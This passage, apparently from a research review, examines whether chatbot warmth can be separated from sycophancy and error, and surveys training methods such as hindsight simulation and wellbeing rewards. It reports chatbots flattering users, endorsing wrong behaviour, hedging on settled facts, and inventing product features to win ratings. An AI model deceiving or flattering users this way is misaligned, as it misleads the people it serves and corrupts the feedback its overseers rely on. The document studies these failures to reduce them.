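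Heavy users are the group with the most worrying correlations and the least experimental evidence. A meta-analysis of 21 papers, cited in the review of mental health harms, found that chatbot use and loneliness were linked in both directions. If both directions are causal, a lonely person could use a chatbot more, become lonelier and use it more again, and even a small effect at each step would add up. Researchers could test this as they did with Facebook, by recruiting people who already use companion apps for an hour or more a day, paying a random half to cut down, and measuring after a month or two how lonely all the participants are and how much they see their friends.

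## Whether a warm tone can be separated from agreement and error

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions of the model were also more sycophantic, and nobody knows whether the people who grieved for GPT-4o missed its tone or its readiness to agree with them. If warmth always brings more agreement and mistakes, developers have to accept both to make a chatbot pleasant. If it only tends to, they can keep the warm tone and train the model to agree less and make fewer mistakes. Some researchers have tested this by making models warmer and counting the mistakes, while others kept the tone instructions the same and changed how much the model agreed.

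### Five models trained to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a limited set of examples. The researchers chose 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts. The warm style included empathy, informal wording, validating language and words like "we".

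They measured warmth by how much a reply sounds like something a friend would say. An older language model, GPT-2, estimates the probability of the reply after openings such as "My friend said" and again after openings such as "The stranger said":

warmth = log P(reply after a warm opening) − log P(reply after a cold opening)

A reply that is twice as probable after the warm opening scores log 2, or about 0.69. Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training examples and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models' replies warmer.

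The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. Warmth training increased wrong answers by 4.9 percentage points on trivia and 8.6 on medicine, with the other two tests in between. The researchers then asked the same questions with an added sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, a false belief or both.

| What the user's message contained | Extra wrong answers from warm models, in percentage points |
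|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Agreement can't explain all of this, since the warm models made more mistakes even when the user had offered no opinion. In an example from the press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), someone simply asks whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model confirms that they were, while the warm one talks about "lots of differing opinions". The warm model seems to avoid offending anyone who might disagree, including people outside the conversation.

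Some reports of the study confused percentage points with percent. If a model gets 12% of answers wrong, a rise of 7.4 percentage points brings that to 19.4%, which is 62% more wrong answers. The same change lowers the share of correct answers from 88% to 80.6%, a drop of about 8%.

The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, as does the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). The press release changed this to "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". For the model in the example, 30% more mistakes would mean 15.6 wrong answers in 100, but 30 percentage points more would mean 42. The press release and a Telegraph report listed in the Oxford Internet Institute's press coverage also called warm chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". Even in percentage points, the range is a misleading summary because the average rise on plain questions was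 below 10 points in all four tests. The range describes the worse combinations of model and question.

### Whether the warmth or the retraining did the damage

Fine-tuning can make a model worse whatever examples are used. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They consistently made fewer mistakes than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

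The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length still left a rise of 7.0 points. They refused harmful requests as often as before and, apart from Llama-8b, did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

However, the cold style isn't a neutral comparison. Direct, concise answers may be easier to get right, and Llama-70b did improve after cold training. A fairer test would also retrain models on the original replies, with no change of tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites.

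They built a second set of 4,803 examples that matched the tasks in their tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support and firm when a user was seeking agreement.

The table averages the changes in accuracy over the three models and over the tests of trivia, misconceptions and medicine that both studies used. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. All figures are in percentage points.

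| Training examples | Factual accuracy | Honesty, Llama | Honesty, Qwen | Honesty, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, original replies | −6.3 | −16 | +32 | −26 |
| ShareGPT, warm replies | −5.9 | −8 | +34 | −11 |
| Matched tasks, all warm | −0.6 | −23 | −9 | −13 |
| Matched tasks, tone varied by task | −1.9 | −8 | +20 | −6 |

Retraining on the original replies reduced factual accuracy as much as retraining on the warm ones did. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the long ShareGPT conversations and the tests, which mostly consist of single questions. When the training examples matched the tests, even a uniformly warm tone barely reduced factual accuracy.

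This is a serious objection to the 7.4-point figure, but it doesn't show that warmth is harmless. The cold models in the earlier study were also trained on ShareGPT, and they kept their accuracy. They were much larger than Shi's models and saw about a tenth as many conversations, and either difference could have protected them. The two smallest models in that study were never given cold training, so the case that retraining did the damage is strongest for them. Retraining alone doesn't easily explain why the damage is so much greater when the user is sad.

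Training on the matched examples may also have offset mistakes that the warm tone caused, because the examples came from the training portions of datasets like those in the tests. Shi and colleagues did not train a version with plain replies for comparison. Honesty fell in all three models when every reply was warm. It held up better when the tone varied by task, but those examples included firm replies to users who wanted agreement, so the models were trained to disagree as well as to change their tone.

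A small reinforcement learning experiment in the same paper is closer to how developers tune for approval. Rewarding one model for empathy made it more empathetic but reduced its factual recall and honesty. The experiment was a single run, with extra rewards only for length and response quality. A developer would normally add a reward for correct answers, which might prevent these declines.

The two teams also disagree about how to measure warmth. Shi and colleagues asked people to rate the empathy of several replies to the same question, then checked whether automatic scores ranked the replies the same way. The friend-or-stranger score matched people's rankings on only 31% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-4o as a judge. Sounding like a friend differs from showing empathy, so a model trained towards one may not have the other.

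### Warm replies that don't give in

Warmth and agreement usually rise and fall together in a model, but not always, which suggests they are not the same thing. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested a related idea by having 13 small language models play characters who were more or less agreeable. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. The correlation was as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, where more agreeable characters tended to be less sycophantic.

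Work on models' internal activations supports this. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) finds that unwarranted agreement, justified agreement and excessive praise correspond to different directions in the activations, and that researchers can steer each without changing the others. A developer might be able to combine Kirk's vector for relationship-seeking with one that reduces unwarranted agreement, though neither study tried this.

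*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that scores current models separately on sycophancy and emotional support. In one example, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects it was deliberate. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. A reply can fail by accepting the accusation or by ignoring how the team lead feels.

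The researchers wrote 500 scenarios of this kind. A language model plays the user, sends five messages and keeps pressing for the answer the user wants. Another model then judges the conversation. Eight models took the test, first with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that told them to put accuracy first. Four of them also took it with a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. These are the failure rates for two of the four:

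| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash, support | GPT-6-Astra, sycophancy | GPT-6-Astra, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Telling a model to be accurate made it much less sycophantic but often colder. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth removed more than half of the sycophancy in two of the four models and about half or more in the other two, while all four acknowledged people's feelings at least as well as before. It reduced sycophancy less than the accuracy prompt did, so some conflict between the two goals remains.

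Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the combined prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. Their measure of support isn't quite a measure of warm tone, because a plainly worded reply can pass if it recognises what the user has shared. But the results show that a model can recognise someone's distress without accepting their account of who caused it. They also show that one-message tests are too easy, since 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the model's first reply, once the user had started to push back.

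### Three weeks of agreement

None of these tests measured effects on users. Researchers studying those effects have mostly kept the tone instructions fixed and varied agreement. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made three versions of GPT-4o with identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning.

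In the main study, 1,364 American adults either used one of these versions or had no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering, or had already done, something that might be unwise. This makes any harm from agreement easier to detect, but it may also make the effects larger than in everyday use.

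People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is 0.20 SD, so a randomly chosen user of the neutral version would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time. Users of the sycophantic version did not spend less time with others.

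The sycophantic version also narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask someone close to them for advice and their inclination to ask the chatbot, by 0.37 points compared with the neutral version. People felt nearly as well understood by the sycophantic chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 for the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this comparison made ordinary conversations less satisfying. Their statistics fit that explanation, but they could not randomly assign how understood people felt, so something else could have affected both ratings.

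In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version led people to expect that they would need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (0.26 SD). Someone who has had that conversation about a friend who has stopped replying might see no need to call anyone else about it.

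The drop in satisfaction needs replication. The researchers had listed it in advance as exploratory, and their statistical correction covered comparisons between groups, not all the study's outcomes. People without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so there is no comparison group for the weekly ratings. People felt better straight after talking to the sycophantic version, but their emotional wellbeing over the three weeks did not differ from that of people using the other two. The sycophantic version also had no significant effect on how well people felt other humans understood them. Still, a loss of satisfaction from agreement after three weeks is worth taking seriously, because Kirk's trial found no average difference in social health between warm and cold models after four.

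Users also may not have experienced the same tone from both versions. To make the neutral version, the researchers had a second model remove any remaining validating or affirming language from the chatbot's replies, which could have removed some kindness along with the agreement. In another of the team's experiments, people rated the sycophantic version 0.54 SD higher on emotional support than the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot therefore probably seemed warmer, even though the instructions on tone were the same.

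### Why people chose the sycophantic version

The same team had 500 people talk briefly to all three versions, unlabeled and in random order, and then choose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

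A developer who used these choices to train a preference model would therefore reward agreement, even though people liked it mostly because it made them feel understood. People can also feel understood by someone who disagrees with them, so a chatbot that is warm without being sycophantic may be possible. The experiment didn't include one, but a fourth version that was openly kind and took no sides would show how many of the 54.6% wanted agreement and how many wanted kindness.

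*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. People enjoyed the conversations mainly because of the validation. A chatbot that acknowledged a user's concerns but gave the facts on both sides might therefore keep much of the enjoyment and entrench opinions less.

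### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of tone and agreement. It first showed that agreement is common, with chatbots across 11 models endorsing users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the community on a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

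In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from that forum. Each person read a warm or neutral reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that GPT-4o wrote the approving replies. They had it rewrite those replies to disapprove in the same style, and then rewrite both kinds in the tone of a close friend without changing the content. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour.

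| Outcome | Imagined dispute, approving minus disapproving | Real quarrel, approving minus disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |

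These differences are in points on scales of about seven points, after statistical adjustment. Willingness to repair, which covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour, was 28% lower with approval in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones. People also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

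The warm style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, and it did not make agreement more or less persuasive. The estimate of agreement's effect on how right people felt has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. The tone groups were of similar size, so the experiment could have missed a tone effect of about 0.3 points, but it would have detected one close to the size of agreement's effect. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to protect users from sycophancy.

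A colder style could even make sycophancy harder to notice. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025), 224 people used a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either adapted its opinions to theirs or kept its own. Adapting lowered people's trust in the complimentary chatbot, perhaps because the combination looked like flattery, but raised their trust in the neutral one. Similarly, in Cheng's experiment, approval raised trust in the model's morals by less when the reply was warm. A developer who removed compliments in response to complaints about flattery could end up with a chatbot that agreed just as often and was more convincing.

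Cheng's results probably overstate how much harm agreement does compared with staying neutral. The experiments had no neutral version because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The comparison was instead a model that told people they had behaved badly, which may have made them more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. Ibrahim's team tested for this kind of effect in 1,099 people and included a neutral chatbot. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic version blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no less willing to consider that person's perspective.

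Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad. In the imagined disputes, the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, but the real quarrels were ambiguous, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The measures also record intentions straight after a conversation, and nobody followed up to see whether people made peace.

### How much of the harm belongs to agreement

The designs differ in what the researchers managed to hold fixed:

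| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, fine-tuning | Warmth of the training replies | The conversations and, by instruction, the facts | 7.4 points more errors, or 11 when the user stated a false belief |
| Shi and colleagues | Warmth of the training replies | The conversations | About the same loss of factual accuracy with warm and original replies |
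| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Agreement | Tone instructions | Lower satisfaction with social interactions and a narrower gap between AI and close people as sources of advice |
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined disputes | Agreement and tone, separately | The disputes | Agreement made people less willing to make amends; tone had no significant effect |

When people ask for advice about their lives, most of the harm these experiments measured comes from the AI agreeing with them rather than from its tone. Only Cheng's experiment varied agreement and tone separately in the advice given to the same people, and tone had no detectable effect on their judgment. The three-week study is weaker evidence for this because its sycophantic version probably also felt warmer.

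The causes of factual errors are harder to separate. In the fine-tuning study, warm models had error rates 12.1 points higher than the originals when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief, and 6.8 points higher when the user expressed neither. So more than half of the larger increase didn't depend on the user expressing a false belief or an emotion. Shi's results suggest that retraining caused some of the 6.8-point increase. The rest may come from how models commonly learn warmth, from text in which kind people often soften or avoid unwelcome facts. Better training examples, such as replies from therapists who disagree with clients kindly, could reduce those errors.

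These studies don't show what warmth does over weeks when the chatbot doesn't agree too readily. Researchers could find out by combining the designs, giving each of four groups a chatbot with a different combination of tone (warm or plain) and agreement (sycophantic or even-handed). About 200 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of tone or agreement as large as the 0.20 SD drop in social satisfaction. Detecting whether agreement does an extra 0.20 SD of damage when the chatbot is warm would take nearly 800 people per group, or about 3,100 in all, a little over twice as many as in the three-week study.

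## Training on hindsight instead of immediate ratings

Participants in the sycophancy experiments mostly judged the advice before acting on it, which is also when developers collect most of their ratings. Raters at that point have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot's words influence the guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which shows raters a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. The Princeton team trained chatbots to advise customers, not to be companions, so it isn't obvious how well the method would work for warmth.

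### How a chatbot can talk up its own rating

If a shop's chatbot falsely tells a shopper that the cheapest television has the 8K resolution she needs, she may be delighted and give the conversation five stars. She learns the truth only when the set arrives, so her rating doesn't reflect her disappointment, and training on it makes such claims more likely. Liang and colleagues found that models trained on immediate ratings often invented or exaggerated good points and left out or played down bad ones.

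Liang and colleagues write on the project's website that a model can also raise its reward by manipulating the rater's emotions. Warmth could raise the reward without any false claim if a user who feels cared for expects the advice to work out well.

The shopper's rating reflects the foresight value of the conversation, which is what she expects to gain given everything she now believes. The expected hindsight value is what she would gain on average according to a source of information that the conversation cannot influence. To define the two values, the paper starts with the utility of everything that happens from the end of the conversation, at time *k*, to *N* steps later:

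U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), for t from k to k + N

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a* is what the user does, θ stands for her preferences and *r* is her gain at each step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. EU(s, z) is the average utility for a user whose state of mind is *z* when the world is in state *s*. The two values are then

foresight value: V→(z) = E[EU(s, z)], with s ~ b(· | z)

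expected hindsight value: V←(z) = E[EU(s, z)], with s ~ P(· | z_W)

In the first formula, the facts about the world come from the user's beliefs, *b*, while in the second they come from a simulator, *P*, with its own information, *z_W*. The user's state of mind still affects what she buys in the second formula, but it no longer affects whether the television has 8K.

Suppose a TV with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper and a TV without it is worth −1, and the false claim makes her 95% sure that this one has 8K. The foresight value of buying is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the chance of 8K is 10% according to the simulator's product information, the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

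### From conversation to update

Liang and colleagues had a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer. Each round of data collection had four steps:

1. The simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two stores, each of which offered three products.
2. It decided whether to buy one of the products or nothing.
3. If it bought something, it found out whether the product had the feature it needed.
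4. It said which store's service was more satisfactory.

For comparison, the researchers also collected choices without the third step. They gathered 10,000 training choices for each of two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and trained the models with two common methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a preference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works without one, directly making the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

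The simulator can make mistakes and still remove the incentive to mislead. Suppose it gets the resolution wrong for one television in five, at random. Recommending a suitable set earns an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and passing off an unsuitable one as suitable earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Honesty earns a higher average reward whenever the simulator is right more than half the time, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change the simulated resolution.

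Systematic mistakes are more harmful. If the simulator overrates one brand, the chatbot can learn to recommend that brand, even though it gains nothing by lying about the brand. The rater also still sees the conversation, so hindsight adds information about the outcome that can outweigh the bonus for warmth, but it does not remove that bonus. If two stores sell equally suitable televisions, the friendlier chatbot may win the comparison.

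### What happened to the customers

The researchers scored each customer's outcome. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. A customer who buys a product with the feature scores the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid. For example, if a customer needs an 8K TV and the two available are $800 and $1,000, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 800/1,000 = 0.8. An average below zero means that customers would have done better to buy nothing.

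These are the results for Llama-2-7B with simulated customers, with satisfaction on a normalised scale:

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction almost to the maximum, while utility fell below zero. Hindsight training raised utility above zero, even when the simulator was the same small model being trained. But satisfaction was much lower, so a developer who compared the models only on satisfaction would have rejected every hindsight-trained model.

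The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
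|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

With real people, the hindsight model's first ratings were almost as high as the other model's, so an A/B test that used only those ratings would have found the two equally good. First ratings correlated significantly with utility for the hindsight model but not for the other model. This suggests that people's immediate ratings may become more useful once a chatbot stops misleading them.

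The shopping was artificial, since participants didn't spend their own money or have to live with a bad television. The researchers told them which feature they needed, generated the two models' replies in advance, and paid them $1.10 for about five minutes.

The training feedback came entirely from a language model. The researchers checked it against 30 people in ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority every time. Ten scenarios are too few to show that it nearly always agrees, because a model that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still have a one-in-20 chance of matching it in all ten. Comparing the model with the majority also ignores minority responses, which can affect what a chatbot learns. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to mislead the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so.

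The honesty carried over to other subjects to some extent. In the version published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues report that training on hindsight also worked better than training on immediate ratings for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The original Llama-3-8B scored 68.5% on a test of sycophancy, which measures how far a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 70.0%, while training on hindsight lowered it to 66.7%. A developer with a seriously sycophantic model would need a much larger reduction.

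One of the paper's failures matters a good deal for warmth. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three on offer had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one qualified. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, because it had adjustable racks and she learned nothing about the $770 one. Her purchase scored only 770/950 = 0.81. Someone who spends her evenings with a companion chatbot is in a similar position, since she can say whether she enjoyed them but not how much she would have enjoyed evenings with other people.

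### Why loneliness is harder to simulate than a purchase

A television either has 8K or it doesn't, and the buyer finds out in one step. Attachment and loneliness develop over weeks, and researchers disagree about how to measure them. The method's mathematics shows what the delay costs. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback approaches the verdict of someone who could see the entire future as *N*, the number of steps shown, increases. Under their assumptions, the remaining error in comparing two outcomes is at most

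γ^(N+1) × (highest gain per step − lowest gain per step) / (1 − γ)

γ^(N+1) is the share of the total weight that lies beyond the last step shown. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a rater who sees 28 days ahead misses 0.99^29, or 75%, of the weight. To miss only 10%, the rater would have to see about 230 days ahead. This is a worst case, because the better of two replies may be obvious much sooner.

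A more basic difficulty is that the simulator needs to be independent of the conversation. It can look up a television's resolution without reading the sales talk, but it can't predict how a month of conversations will affect someone's loneliness without knowing what those conversations were like, so the chatbot's words can influence the forecast again. A language model that reads "I'll always be here for you" may predict a comforted user, because kind words usually comfort people in the stories it learned from. Training would then favour sentences that make simulated users feel less lonely, whether or not they help real ones. A developer could reduce this risk by withholding the wording and giving the simulator only measurements, such as minutes of use and levels of warmth and agreement. The forecasts would be cruder but harder for the chatbot to manipulate.

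For the user whose friend had stopped replying, such a simulator would have to predict whether she writes to the friend, how the friend responds, whether she comes back to the chatbot instead, and how often she sees other people a month later. Researchers could test it on the participants in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving it only their first questionnaires and the chatbot version each person received. A good simulator should predict that liking for the warm versions fades, sadness at parting grows and average wellbeing stays the same. It should also have to identify which people got worse, because a simulator that predicted no change in anyone's wellbeing would still get the average right. An unpublished trial would be a stricter test, because a language model may have read the results of a published one.

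Even an accurate simulator would give little guidance about single replies. The trial's results for emotional health are consistent with an effect of at most about 0.05 SD from a month of warmth. If the 20 conversations contributed equally, each would account for 0.0025 SD, and an experiment would need about 2.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Comparing whole months with different versions of a chatbot would make more sense, but no such comparison would show which replies made the difference.

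Simulation has one advantage over waiting for real users to report back, which is that a simulated outcome can include facts the real user might never hear, such as that the friend was ill all along. People who adopt a false belief may never discover the mistake or report it. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of the Claude conversations they analysed, more than twice the rate for actions that didn't fit the user's values.

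### Rewards that look a few turns ahead

Other researchers have trained models on how a conversation develops, which is easier to simulate than a month of someone's life. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, scored each possible reply by simulating the next few turns with GPT-4o-mini as the user. The reward for the resulting conversation was

task success − penalty for length + a language model's score for interactivity

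Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and the amount of computation needed. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, people were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the original, and they finished 10.4% faster. A developer who wanted longer sessions would have counted the saved time as a loss. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

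The training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but also in 28% of clear ones, up from about 10%. Some participants in the writing study had to repeat information.

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) came closer to training for warmth. Researchers at Tencent had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, talk to simulated users about problems such as academic stress and quarrels. After each reply, the simulator updated the user's mood on a scale from 0 to 100. The reward was the user's mood at the end of the conversation, which lasted at most ten turns. The model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The researchers instructed the model to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, so the training rewarded better moods while encouraging relationship-seeking behaviour.

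The test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, and a high score on it may not rule out sycophancy. A version of GPT-4o labelled 0326, apparently from 26 March 2025, scored 79.9, the second-highest result among the commercial models. It dates from about the same time as the version OpenAI restored after the April update, and Altman had called that version too sycophantic as well. Mood at the end of a chat is also a poor measure of wellbeing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions slightly improved mood at the end of a chat but did not improve wellbeing after a month.

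*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeMo, a method that separately scores a simulated user's emotional relief and their progress in thinking the problem through, and rewards both. Relief gets more weight when the user is very upset, because they need comfort first. For example, if the weights are 0.8 for relief and 0.2 for clear thinking, a reply that raises relief by 10 points and clear thinking by 5 earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. If one score rises and the other falls, the weights become equal. A soothing reply that raises relief by 10 but lowers clear thinking by 6 then earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, instead of the 6.8 it would have earned under the original weights. This rule reduces the reward for comforting people at the expense of their judgment, though the reward in this example is still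 positive.

NeMo averaged 79.1 on the two scores, against 66.9 for RLVER. When Bo and colleagues changed how the simulated users' needs shifted, the lead shrank from 12.2 points to 3.5. Four people who compared transcripts also preferred NeMo's conversations on most criteria, but they were judging conversations about simulated users' problems rather than their own. Nobody has reported NeMo's effect on real users' moods.

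Meta saw a similar sign of overfitting when the twelfth version of its social chatbot failed. Nie and colleagues report that the preference model strongly favoured that version on prompts from users, but favoured it on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. They now treat a large gap between the two figures as a danger sign. A developer who trains on simulated wellbeing could likewise test with a second, independently built simulator and stop training when the two give different results.

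These methods consider only the next few minutes of a conversation, and extending them further is difficult. NeMo did best with a horizon of two turns, because later replies and changes in the user's state added noise. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), which covers tutoring, writing and medical recommendations, also notes that users' varied behaviour makes it hard to train a model to estimate the value of each turn. In *UserRL* (2025), which used eight simulated environments, scoring whole conversations worked better than distinguishing finely between turns. But crediting individual replies worked better in NeMo, so the best choice may depend on the task. None of these experiments shows that a simulator could predict what happens to a user over the next month.

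### Rewards for leaving decisions to the user

Developers could also reward a model for leaving people in control, which avoids the need to forecast wellbeing. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to programming assistants. Its method, Empower, teaches an assistant to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. It uses a language model to estimate the probability of each next piece of text in programs people have already written, then trains the assistant on the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold.

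Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2. The first three have a combined probability of 0.77, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.15, so the assistant learns to stop after three. The method requires no ratings, so the assistant cannot earn a reward through flattery.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred the Empower assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but they accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. The study was small and measured approval, not whether programmers kept their skills or wrote better software months later.

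The goal fits a problem Sharma and colleagues found in personal conversations, where some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later felt the words weren't their own. But the method might leave the wrong part to the user. The most predictable words in an apology are "I'm sorry", and those may be the ones a person most needs to choose for herself. A version for conversations would have to recognise which words matter to the user, which predictability doesn't measure.

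### Asking real users later

None of these teams trained a model on what real users said weeks after taking its advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting judgments after people have acted on the advice, but Anderson and colleagues note that developers rarely measure such outcomes.

Late reports could be biased too. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users regret a chatbot's advice, and the company surveys everyone a month later. If 5% of those with regrets reply, compared with 15% of the others, 15 of the 120 replies will report regret. The company would estimate regret at 12.5% when the true figure is 30%, and training on those replies would underweight the people the advice had hurt. Paying a random sample of users to answer, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, would reduce the bias but provide far fewer ratings than a thumbs-up button.

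## Proposals and policies for training on wellbeing

At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Anderson and colleagues called on chatbot providers to offer at least one widely accessible mode that they train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. Users would have to switch it on, and the ordinary chatbot would remain the default. Reports that users give later are central to the plan.

In this mode the user would also choose the chatbot's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. For the user whose friend has stopped replying, a concierge would write the message, a collaborator would go through possible reasons for the silence, and a coach might ask why she has waited two weeks instead of calling. A coach that disagreed with her would have to explain why briefly, based on her goals or the evidence. She could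 overrule it or change its role at any time.

### Three ways to score reassurance

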